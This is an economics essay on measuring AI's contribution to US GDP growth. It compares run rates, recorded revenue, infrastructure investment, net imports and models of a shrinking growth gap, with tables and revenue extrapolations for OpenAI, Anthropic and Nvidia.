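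These are run rates, not annual revenues. A company typically calculates its run rate by multiplying its latest month's revenue by 12, as the programmer Willison (2026) explains. The result is close to a year's revenue when sales are steady, but far too high when sales are multiplying, because earlier months brought in much less than the latest one. If the combined run rate grew at a steady percentage pace from $6.5 billion to $30 billion during 2025, the two companies' revenue that year would have been only about $15 billion.

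Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing allow a direct comparison of its run rate with its recorded revenue. Its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* gives its recorded revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. If Anthropic earned at October's rate for the whole fourth quarter, its 2026 revenue would be about $53 billion, a third less than the run rate. Anthropic also records the full price when a customer buys access through a cloud platform, whereas OpenAI records only its own share.

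Revenue also differs from value added. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million. That $5 billion isn't part of Anthropic's own value added, which is roughly its staff costs plus depreciation, minus the loss. National accounts would also add any spending on new models that counts as investment in research.

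Some of the computing takes place abroad and counts toward other countries' GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that only about half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States.

But developers' revenue also misses much of what AI computing produces. Meta, for example, uses its data centres mainly for its own applications. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its collection *Economic impact of AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025.

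### What companies spend on computing infrastructure

Investment figures are larger. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle reported about $150 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) equates this to about 2% of US GDP. That total includes data centres abroad and spending unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025; the company also owns many warehouses.

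Counting only investment inside the United States, Epoch AI estimates that computing infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of about 1.5% and attributes only about 0.8% of GDP to AI. Companies were already spending about 0.7% of GDP on computers and data centres between 2015 and 2022, so counting the whole 1.4% as AI would nearly double the estimate of AI's share.

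Epoch AI separates the AI part by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending to the present and attributing everything above it to AI. It then adds data centre construction and its own estimate of networking equipment. The result will be too low if companies have cut non-AI computer purchases to pay for AI, and too high if those purchases have grown faster than their old trend. Soto and colleagues warn that such baselines become less reliable over time.

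### Value added, and the missing official account

The share formula uses value added, and the closest estimate of that is Korinek and McKelvey's nominal AI GDP, which was 0.81% of US GDP in 2025 and growing about 145% a year. It nearly equals Epoch AI's figure for AI investment, but this is a coincidence, because nominal AI GDP measures what AI chips produced, while Epoch AI's figure measures what companies spent on new chips and buildings.

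Korinek and McKelvey's figure includes an estimated $164 billion of revenue from AI services in the United States in 2025, more than ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic would have earned worldwide on the calculation above. Part of the gap reflects real activity, because other companies do most AI computing and many people use AI for free. But the estimate is of what the computing should have earned, based on its cost and an assumed margin. If companies ran many of their chips at a loss, or for products that brought in little extra money, AI's value added was smaller.

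Rental prices make a large figure more plausible. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building and cooling. Cloud companies advertised similar racks for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and running one costs about $0.2 million. A fully rented data centre could therefore generate more value added in a year than it cost to build. But large customers negotiate their own contracts, so average prices may be lower.

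An official figure would help, and BEA could produce one with a satellite account, a standard tool that gathers activities official statistics spread across many industries. BEA has built such accounts for the marine economy (1.8% of GDP in 2022) and the digital economy (10.0%). To build one for AI, BEA would choose the relevant products, estimate how much of each is AI, and trace that output to the industries that made it.

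Highfill and colleagues, who work at BEA, describe obstacles at every stage of measuring AI. Existing definitions are very broad. The US patent office's version covers eight technologies, including speech, vision and planning. Trade statistics don't separate AI chips from other chips. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 reported spending money on it, but the agency hasn't asked consistently since. No official price index covers AI products specifically. Buying private data would cost BEA money, and adding AI questions to government surveys would take many years.

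### One formula, five dates

The next table applies the waiting-time formula to each measure in current prices, giving conditional results rather than forecasts. The rest of the economy grows 5% a year, about the rate of nominal US GDP growth in 2025, and the threshold is one percentage point of extra nominal growth. The first row is based on an assumed US GDP of $32.5 trillion in 2026, 5.6% more than in 2025.

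| Measure | Share of GDP | Annual growth assumed | Share needed | Date AI adds one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's run rate, August 2026 | 0.32% | 200% | 0.51% | early 2027 |
| All generative AI's run rate, as a share of world GDP, August 2026 | 0.1% | 200% | 0.51% | early 2028 |
| AI infrastructure investment, first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 55% | 2.0% | mid-2028 |
| All computing infrastructure investment, first quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 33% | 3.6% | spring 2030 |
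| AI value added, 2025 | 0.81% | 145% | 0.72% | spring 2025 |

The largest measure of AI is the last to add a percentage point to GDP growth. Investment in all computing infrastructure starts at 1.4% of GDP, but its share took about three years to double, which implies growth of only 33% a year. At that pace, it must reach 3.6% of GDP to add a point. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic starts at less than a quarter of the size but adds a point three years sooner.

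The growth rates are therefore the weakest part of the table. Revenue is assumed to triple every year, as You and Bye report it did in 2024. The two companies have grown faster than that since, but Anthropic's run rate rose only from $65 billion to $81 billion between the end of July and the end of October 2026. At that pace it would grow by a factor of 2.4 in a year, and using 2.4 for both companies moves the date in the first row to the summer of 2027. If only half of their revenue became American value added, the date would move by about eight months. The 55% growth rate for AI infrastructure is the nominal growth of all computer investment in a single quarter of 2026.

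The two investment rows also show when spending would add a percentage point to demand, before subtracting imports. The revenue rows treat all sales as value added. The second row at least compares worldwide revenue with world GDP, so both figures cover the same geography, and the result happens to match the base case's starting share of 0.1%.

Korinek and McKelvey's measure had already passed its threshold in 2025. If AI value added kept growing 145% a year, it would contribute 1.1 percentage points of extra nominal growth between 2025 and 2026. The GDP data don't show whether this is happening, because one point is smaller than the normal variation in annual growth, and AI sold to other businesses doesn't raise GDP by itself.

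### Investment minus imports

Economists more commonly look for AI in GDP growth through spending, adding up the contributions of AI-related investment and subtracting the contribution of AI-related imports.

Soto and colleagues include software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and subtract net imports of computers and their parts. Some imported computers go to households and aren't investment, so they scale imports down. If the country imported $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, they would multiply imports by 0.6. The categories are still crude. Power facilities serve ordinary factories as well as data centres, and the calculation excludes communications equipment because so much of it has nothing to do with AI.

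The subtraction for imports is large because AI-related goods made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh, reported by Axios. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment contributed 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, investment contributed about 1.18 points, or 0.73 after subtracting net imports.

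In an accounting study published in January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues apply the same approach to all information-processing equipment and software, a broader category. In the first quarter of 2025, this investment contributed more than one percentage point to GDP growth before imports were subtracted and about 0.3 points after, because computer imports had risen at an annual rate of 236%.

The next table combines the two studies. Most of the growth rates are the latest ones in Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, and in Brown's earlier report, *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (2026). The figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026). The contributions use earlier data.

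| Quarter | Real GDP growth (annual rate) | Contribution of AI-related investment after imports (points) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 0.1% | 0.3 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, second | 4.0% | 0.6 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, third | 4.4% | 0.2 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, fourth | 0.2% | 0.1 | Soto and colleagues |
| 2026, first | 2.5% | 0.7 | Soto and colleagues |

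AI's contributions to GDP growth average about 0.4 percentage points and explain almost none of the swings in growth. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, GDP growth fell by more than four percentage points, while AI's contribution fell by about 0.1 points.

Subtracting imports may understate AI's contribution. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make them, so the price of an imported server includes Nvidia's profit, which is American income. The national accounts should offset this by recording an export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that they may not capture all of it. Epoch AI estimates that the statistics miss most of Nvidia's US-generated income and have therefore understated GDP growth by about 0.3 points, a gap that could reach two points by 2028. Adding 0.3 to the average in the table would raise AI's contribution to about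 0.7 points, still less than one point.

### Adding up industries instead

The production method adds up the growth in value added in the industries that supply AI. Since value added already excludes purchases from other firms, economists don't need to subtract imports separately. The method also counts what existing data centres earn, which the investment figures don't include.

Carpinelli and colleagues applied it to computer and electronics manufacturing, data processing and related information services, and computer systems design. Together these industries contributed 0.48 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.69 in the second, or about 40% of growth over the half-year. The expenditure method gave 0.3 and 0.6 for the same quarters.

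The two methods count different activities, so their close agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Soto and colleagues count data-centre construction as AI spending, but the builders' value added belongs to the construction industry. More than half of the second quarter's 0.69 points came from computer systems design, which includes a lot of ordinary IT work. Carpinelli and colleagues accept that their figures probably overstate AI's contribution.

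### Where the 92% figure came from

In the autumn of 2025, many news reports said that data centres had supplied 92% of US growth in the first half of the year. The number comes from a post on X by Jason Furman on 27 September, according to *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Furman wrote that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth, and that without these categories GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

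The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. At the time, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) put GDP growth at -0.6% in the first quarter and 3.8% in the second, an average of about 1.6%. Ninety-two percent of that is roughly 1.5 points, leaving 0.1. But the category includes office computers and ordinary business software, and the calculation doesn't subtract imported equipment. Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, attributed 70% of growth in the same half-year to the AI boom before subtracting imports. After subtracting them, its estimate was similar to Carpinelli and colleagues' figure of about 20%.

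In an interview transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, Furman called the 92% "a mechanical accounting exercise" and distinguished it from what would have happened without the boom. In that case, the country would have imported fewer chips, and interest rates would probably have been lower, which would have encouraged building elsewhere. But the boom had raised share prices, and some of that wealth had gone into consumer spending. Overall, Furman guessed that data centres accounted for about half of growth.

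Shares of growth are also unstable when growth is low. BEA has since revised growth in the first two quarters of 2025 to 0.1% and 4.0%, an average of about 2.0%. If technology investment still contributed the same 1.5 points, its share of growth would fall from 92% to about 71% without any change in AI. In the figures Furman had, GDP shrank in the first quarter, so a positive contribution that quarter would have been a negative percentage of growth.

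Percentage points avoid this problem, but they still depend on the treatment of imports. CFO Dive reports that the St. Louis Fed estimated AI's contribution to growth in the first three quarters of 2025 at 0.97 points, more than the 0.81 points from technology investment in 2000. Carpinelli and colleagues subtract imports, and their figures for the same three quarters average less than 0.4 points.

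### The third quarter of 2026

BEA revised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because of investment and consumer spending. This looked like the acceleration economists had been waiting for. A separate estimate based on incomes put growth at 4.4%, so the strength doesn't seem peculiar to the spending data.

Demand grew even faster than output, with consumer spending and private fixed investment together rising at a 5.8% rate. In the first estimate, business investment grew nearly 13%, its fastest pace since 2020, but trade subtracted 3.3 points from GDP growth as imports surged and exports fell. Consumer spending contributed 2.5 points.

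The economist Menzie Chinn compared AI-related investment with AI-related imports in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), after BEA had revised both upward. Investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. On this accounting, the 4.3% growth came almost entirely from the rest of the economy.

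That probably understates AI's effect on activity. Chinn's comparison leaves out data centres and power stations, which American workers build. Chinn also cautions that the effect on the economy depends on how each kind of spending affects other demand. An imported chip displaces little American production because it has few domestic substitutes.

However, AI spending may have reduced other investment. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that the boom is drawing construction workers away from other projects, and notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Housing construction fell at a 3.3% rate in the quarter as mortgage rates rose. Contributions to GDP growth don't measure how much of the lost construction would have gone ahead without AI.

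Forecasters expected growth to slow to about 2.9% in the fourth quarter, according to *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026). Quarterly growth normally varies so much that a slowdown of that size would be little evidence about AI either way.

### Computers are getting more expensive

Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades until the AI boom, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Rainey's figure of 37.4% for the growth of computer investment is adjusted for inflation, so nominal spending rose at an annual rate of about 55%. The growth rate for AI infrastructure in the table of dates comes from this nominal figure.

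This reverses the pattern of the 1980s and 1990s, when computer output grew rapidly but computers' share of spending barely changed. Prices are now rising, so the share grows faster than the quantity of equipment. Applying the 55% growth to real GDP would therefore overstate AI's contribution, because almost a third of that growth comes from higher prices.

Even when equipment prices rise, AI services can become cheaper to produce if better models and software get enough extra work out of each server. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

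### Which kind of visibility AI has reached

AI clearly shows up in GDP in only one of the three senses, spending to build it, and only when that spending is measured as demand, without subtracting imports. By that measure, AI-related investment contributed more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2026. After subtracting imports, the contribution averages about 0.4 points across the quarters with estimates, and it is below one point in each of them.

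Sales of AI services may already be large enough to matter, but official data don't show them separately. The categories that contain them grow at ordinary rates because they contain so much else. Exports of computer services were running at $82 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025, only 11% more than a year earlier. At the time, revenue was growing by more than 20% a year at the three largest public clouds and more than quadrupling at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Until someone separates AI from the rest of these categories, the evidence that its value added has passed the one-point threshold rests mainly on Korinek and McKelvey's assumptions about what computing earns.

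There is no convincing evidence yet that AI has made its users more productive. Baker expected productivity growth of slightly over 2% for the third quarter of 2026, less than in the boom of the late 1990s. In 2025, GDP grew unexpectedly fast despite weak hiring. Furman thought AI might finally be showing up in the figures, but that quirks of measurement and timing more likely explained the growth than a sudden change in productivity. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI, but their data, published in July 2026, showed little sign of one.

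## Will the growth gap last long enough?

The growth gap would have to last longer than fast growth usually does. The waiting-time formula and all the dates worked out for AI in 2026 depend on a constant gap. If the gap in the base case instead halves every three and a half years, the AI sector never adds a full percentage point to GDP growth and never reaches 3% of GDP.

AI revenue doesn't yet show which path the sector is on. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, and faster still in early 2026, but its growth slowed sharply over the summer.

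### How a shrinking gap limits the share

Suppose the gap starts at *g* and shrinks continuously at a rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *g* × e^(−*kt*). The logit of the share rises each year by that year's gap. If the gap is constant, the yearly rises add up without limit and the share approaches 100%. If the gap shrinks exponentially, they add up to a finite total:

total rise in the logit = *g* / *k*

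A car that coasts to a stop covers a limited distance for the same reason.

In the base case, *g* is 0.673. If *k* is 0.2, the gap shrinks by 18% a year and the logit rises by a total of 3.37, from −6.91 to −3.54, which is a share of 2.8%. The sector becomes 29 times as large relative to the rest of the economy, and then stops gaining.

| Years from the start | AI sector's growth over the next year | AI sector's share of GDP | Extra growth over the next year (points) |
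|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.10% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.30% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.64% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 23% | 1.04% | 0.21 |
| 8 | 15% | 1.45% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.81% | 0.16 |
| 15 | 5% | 2.39% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 3% | 2.66% | 0.03 |

Extra growth peaks at about 0.2 points after about six years, when the gap starts to fall faster than the share rises. The sector still reaches 1.02% of GDP, the share at which it becomes visible in the base case. But by then it is growing 23% a year instead of 100%, and at that rate it would have to make up almost 5% of GDP to add a full point.

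The outcome is very sensitive to *k*, as the next table shows. The other inputs keep their base-case values, so the results depend on those values and are not forecasts.

| *k* | Gap halves every | Final share of GDP | Highest extra growth (points) | Years until the sector adds one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 100% | 98 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.9 years | 99.9% | 23 | 4.4 |
| 0.10 | 6.9 years | 46% | 2.5 | 6.6 |
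| 0.15 | 4.6 years | 8.2% | 0.5 | never |
| 0.20 | 3.5 years | 2.8% | 0.2 | never |
| 0.30 | 2.3 years | 0.9% | 0.1 | never |

The AI sector can add one percentage point to GDP growth only if the growth gap takes at least 5.6 years to halve (*k* below about 0.12). It can reach half the economy only if the gap takes at least 7.1 years to halve (*k* below about 0.10).

The starting share matters more when the gap shrinks. A tenfold error in the share moved the date by 3.4 years when the gap was constant, but now it can determine whether the event happens at all. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI value added was 0.81% of GDP in 2025 and growing 145% a year. If the rest of the economy grows 5% in nominal terms and *k* is 0.2, AI's share still climbs to 36% of GDP, and extra nominal growth peaks at 3.7 points around 2031. So a rapidly shrinking gap would keep a tiny sector from becoming visible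 in GDP, but perhaps not one already near 1%.

### Extrapolating AI revenue

AI forecasters have argued the most about how long the gap will last. Many want to know when AI will be able to do most human work, and they use revenue as a clue because it is harder to game than a benchmark.

One calculation from 2025 estimates that AI will account for 20% of US GDP, or about $6 trillion, in 2029 if AI companies' revenue keeps tripling every year. It starts with their revenue of roughly $20 billion in 2025 and assigns half of it to the United States. It then assumes that each dollar of revenue adds ten dollars to GDP, because AI companies capture only part of the value they create, so $600 billion of US revenue would be enough. That is 60 times the starting level, which would take just under four years to reach. Most of the increase would come in the last year, when GDP might grow by around 10%.

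The tenfold multiplier is the least certain number in the calculation, but lowering it to three raises the required revenue to $2 trillion and delays the date by only 1.1 years. The assumption that revenue keeps tripling matters more. The forecaster expected growth to slow, and gave about a 35% chance that it would stay at least exponential all the way to $600 billion before 2030. Progress in AI might stall, chip factories might run out of capacity, or the past growth might have come from a few industries with limited demand. Better systems could also attract new buyers fast enough for growth to speed up.

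A bolder argument is based on Anthropic's revenue alone, which grew about tenfold a year for three years and was running at around $10 billion a year at the end of 2025. At the same growth rate, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion a year at the end of 2028. A further premise is that the leading AI company's revenue will be between those two amounts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. AGI would then arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

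Critics replied that this is circular. If no company could earn $10 trillion without AGI, anyone who assumes the trend will continue that far has already assumed AGI. Defenders answered that revenue growth is evidence of how quickly AI is becoming useful, even if it can't prove where the trend ends.

A more specific objection is that Anthropic's computing capacity was likely to roughly triple each year, so tenfold revenue growth would require it to more than triple its revenue per unit of computing every year. Earlier it could move chips from research to serving customers, but that works only until no research chips are left. Others pointed out that customers have to take the money for AI from elsewhere in their budgets. Some thought that AI not much better than today's could earn trillions after another decade of adoption, in which case high revenue would not imply AGI.

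Both calculations depend on the growth gap staying wide while the AI sector grows from a fraction of one percent of the economy to a large part of it, whether or not anyone calls the result AGI. Past revenue growth alone can't establish that the gap will last.

### Erdil's case for a slowdown

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) uses the same kind of evidence to argue for a much later date. He asks when AI will be able to do all the work that people can do remotely. He estimates that such jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide, and asks when AI revenue will reach that amount. He tracks Nvidia's revenue because the chipmaker publishes quarterly accounts and sells to nearly everyone who builds AI.

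If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil considers linear growth too pessimistic and exponential growth too optimistic. He prefers a path between them, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% under linear growth.

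His main precedent is the internet. By his figures, internet companies' worldwide revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom boom, growth slowed by a factor of ten, and inflation-adjusted revenue doubled at most twice more over the next quarter of a century. The internet sector is a better comparison for AI than any single company because sector-wide revenue leaves out firms' gains at each other's expense.

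The 30% rule ties the sector's growth rate to its size, whereas the tables assume the rate decays exponentially with time. Under the rule, revenue rises with roughly the square of elapsed time. In the base case, the rule gives much the same answer as *k* = 0.2. Extra growth climbs to about 0.26 percentage points after 22 years, when the sector is 4% of GDP, and then declines.

Erdil expects AI to transform the economy once it has automated enough work to speed up investment, chip production and research. But he thinks these effects will be large only after AI is widespread, and so won't prevent an earlier slowdown. He also noted that AI revenue per chip had stayed roughly constant since the release of ChatGPT, so revenue had grown only about as fast as the number of chips. He put the chance of fully automating remote work within ten years at about 30%, and his median estimate was 20 years.

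By late 2026, Nvidia's revenue had outgrown the straight-line path. That path adds $80 billion a year, so growth would have fallen below 50% once revenue passed $160 billion, but revenue was still doubling every year. This doesn't yet show whether revenue is following the exponential path or Erdil's own, since the two differ little over the first year or two.

### How rarely large companies keep doubling

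The usual reason to expect a slowdown is that companies grow more slowly as they get bigger. According to You and Bye, technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year. Zoom and Moderna were both already above that level when they roughly doubled their sales in a single quarter during the pandemic, and both stopped growing soon afterwards.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far been exceptions to the record of other companies. Together they tripled their revenue in 2024 and more than quadrupled it in 2025. Their growth may still slow as other companies' growth did. You and Bye sketch an ordinary slowdown, in which annual revenue growth falls from tripling to doubling, then to 50%, and then to the 20% or 30% typical of mature technology giants.

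Suppose all generative AI revenue, which is about 0.1% of world GDP, follows that path, with each step lasting one year and growth then staying at 25%, while the rest of the economy grows 5% in nominal terms. By the share formula, extra growth rises to 0.27 points in the second year and falls to 0.15 in the fourth. The sector needs about 14 years to add one point to annual growth. If revenue had kept tripling, that would have taken a year and a half.

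OpenAI's revenue growth has spurted and then slowed before. Its revenue was only $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT raised that to a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023, and growth then slowed to a factor of three in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which became much more useful in late 2025, may have set off a similar spurt in 2026. If so, growth will slow again unless AI passes another such threshold, such as doing large projects or general office work.

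Growth can come from diffusion, as more people adopt existing AI, or from progress, as models improve. Diffusion runs out after a few years, while progress lasts as long as models keep improving. If each improvement starts its own wave of adoption, the series of S-curves can look like one long exponential. But better models will add much less growth if most customers who want AI will soon have it.

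You and Bye also calculate, in their words "very naively", that frontier AI would match today's world economy in about six years if its revenue kept tripling. The odds formula, which allows for growth in the rest of the economy, gives 6.6 years for it to reach half of world GDP. Few people would accept that as a forecast, but anyone who rejects it has to expect the growth gap to shrink a great deal within that time.

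### What revenue did in 2026

The next table converts the two companies' combined run rate into a growth gap, assuming the rest of the economy grows 5% a year in nominal terms. Most of the run rates come from You and Bye. The last one, $131 billion at the end of October 2026, is the sum of Anthropic's $81 billion and about $50 billion for OpenAI.

| Period | Combined run rate | Equivalent growth in a year | Growth gap |
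|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.08 |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7-fold | 1.50 |
| January to March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 11-fold | 2.38 |
| April to July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 7-fold | 1.89 |
| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4-fold | 0.84 |

During 2026 the gap shrank very quickly, at a *k* of about 1.8. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the companies' revenue as a share of GDP would level off at about 1.5 times its October level. But the gap widened from 2024 to 2025, and revenue grew 4.4-fold in the first ten months of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Annual figures would show no slowdown. The dates and amounts are also too rough for precise comparisons over a few months, as You and Bye warn. Even the latest gap, 0.84, is wider than the base case's 0.67.

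Recorded revenue reacts more slowly than run rates because it averages over a whole quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47%. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The two companies' combined revenue grew about 48% in three months, a rate that would multiply it almost fivefold in a year. But *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had expected.

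Both extrapolations have held up so far. If AI companies' revenue tripled from $20 billion, it would reach $60 billion in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first three quarters, and OpenAI's was about $17 billion in the second and third. At their latest run rates, they would add more than $30 billion in the fourth quarter, so the two alone should pass $80 billion.

To stay on its trend, Anthropic needed a run rate of about $100 billion by the end of 2026. Willison records the company's statements that its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $30 billion in early April, so it more than tripled in about three months. Any limit set by computing had not stopped growth by then. The run rate was $81 billion in October, and two more months of growth like October's would bring it to $100 billion. Staying on trend through the end of 2027 would take another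 tenfold rise, to $1 trillion, but at its pace since July the company would grow only 2.4-fold.

One month's growth is a poor guide to that pace. Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* that the run rate rose about 14% in October, after rising about 9% over the previous two months combined. Anthropic warns investors that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

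### One company is not the sector

Some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. In the first ten months of 2026, its run rate grew ninefold while the two companies' combined run rate grew 4.4-fold. The difference is a factor of about two, because Anthropic's share of the combined total rose from 30% to 62%. That share can't double again, since going from 62% to 100% would multiply it by only 1.6. A forecast that applies Anthropic's growth rate to the whole sector therefore starts with too wide a growth gap.

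The same mistake can make a slowdown look worse than it is. In October, Anthropic's run rate rose about 14% and OpenAI's hardly changed. Their combined run rate rose 8%, which would still multiply it by 2.6 over a year. Forlini links OpenAI's stall partly to the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model, and mentions that Google has been gaining market share. Customers who switch from OpenAI to Google lower OpenAI's growth without changing the sector's.

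Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a similar explanation for Anthropic's weak third quarter. Users disliked several of its models, OpenAI had released an impressive one, and some people claim summer is a slow season. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's figure fits that. These explanations would matter less if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed at the same time, and their combined growth from August to October was well below its earlier pace.

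Adding up companies' revenue also counts some sales twice, as in the earlier example of the AI company and its cloud provider. Total revenue can therefore grow faster than the sector as more services resell other developers' models.

### What would show the gap closing

Each of these signs could appear well before a change in GDP growth:

- **Less growth across all developers over a full year.** In the base case, *k* has to stay below about 0.12 for the sector to add one point to GDP growth. Two years after it was doubling, the sector would still have to be growing at about 72% a year. A lower rate would suggest that it is going to miss the threshold, unless it started from a larger share.
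- **New models that don't bring in new revenue.** This would mean that progress had stopped creating waves of adoption. One disappointing release isn't enough, because customers may simply have preferred a rival's model.
- **Customers who stop spending more.** Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders blame OpenAI's stall on this. Anthropic has relied heavily on finding new large customers. Those paying at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, by Ehsan's account, about as fast as its revenue. Another year like that would require around 150,000 of them.
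- **Price cuts that no longer pay for themselves.** Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue, Nolan reports, or a tenth of the increase it would otherwise have had. If usage kept soaring while revenue grew no faster than GDP, AI would have started to follow the path of computers.
- **Cancelled orders for computing.** Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Cancellations would be a strong sign that companies expect less demand. Continued construction would be weaker evidence of the opposite, because much of it would go ahead under existing contracts even after revenue had slowed.

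## What does AI add to GDP outside its own sector?

AI could add more to GDP through the people who use it than through its own sector. It could also add less than AI companies' sales suggest, because some of those sales replace sales elsewhere in the economy. The share formula leaves out both effects by assuming that the rest of the economy grows at the same rate with AI as without it.

To drop that assumption, let *r* be the growth the rest of the economy would have had without AI, and *b* the percentage points that AI adds to it. A negative *b* means that AI slows the rest down. Then

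extra growth = *s* × (*a* − *r*) + (1 − *s*) × *b*

While the AI sector is small, 1 − *s* is close to 1, so nearly all of *b* passes into GDP growth. Even a small *b* can therefore add more to GDP growth than the sector's own doubling does.

### A small gain among users

Suppose GDP is $30 trillion and the AI sector makes up 0.1% of it, or $30 billion. The sector doubles in a year, and businesses buy the additional $30 billion of services. With these services, 5% of the country's workers get 6% more done, which raises output by 0.3%, or $90 billion. Their employers pay $30 billion of that to the AI sector and keep $60 billion. The AI sector adds 0.1 percentage points to GDP growth, and its customers add 0.2.

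If the workers had produced only $30 billion more, their employers would have broken even and GDP would have risen by $30 billion. If they had produced nothing more, GDP would not have risen at all, as in the earlier law firm example. So when AI companies sell to businesses, the users' gain determines how much GDP rises, and AI revenue is the part of that gain that AI companies collect. The 2025 calculation that counted ten dollars of GDP for each dollar of AI revenue implies that AI companies collect a tenth of the gain.

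The next table shows how much this matters for the base case, assuming each extra dollar of AI output changes output elsewhere by a fixed amount.

| Change in the rest of the economy per extra dollar of AI output | AI share needed to add one point | Years until then |
|---|---|---|
| −$1.00 | none is enough | never |
| −$0.50 | 2.04% | 4.5 |
| $0 | 1.02% | 3.5 |
| +$2.00 | 0.34% | 1.8 |
| +$9.00 | 0.10% | 0 |

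Large gains among users also make the AI sector's share a worse guide to AI's effect on GDP. If AI raised growth elsewhere from 2% to 10% a year, a sector that doubled every year would grow 82% a year relative to the rest of the economy, instead of 96%. Its share would rise more slowly even though GDP was growing much faster.

### Hulten's theorem

Economists often estimate AI's total effect on GDP with a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. If an industry becomes slightly more productive, GDP rises by the percentage gain multiplied by the industry's Domar weight, which is its sales divided by GDP.

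The weight uses sales instead of value added because a more productive supplier also saves on the materials it buys. If it needs 1% less of every input to make the same goods, it frees resources worth about 1% of its sales. Domar weights therefore add up to more than 100%. In 2007, the combined sales of all US industries were 1.8 times GDP, so a 1% productivity gain in every industry would have raised GDP by about 1.8%. The theorem assumes efficient markets and a small gain.

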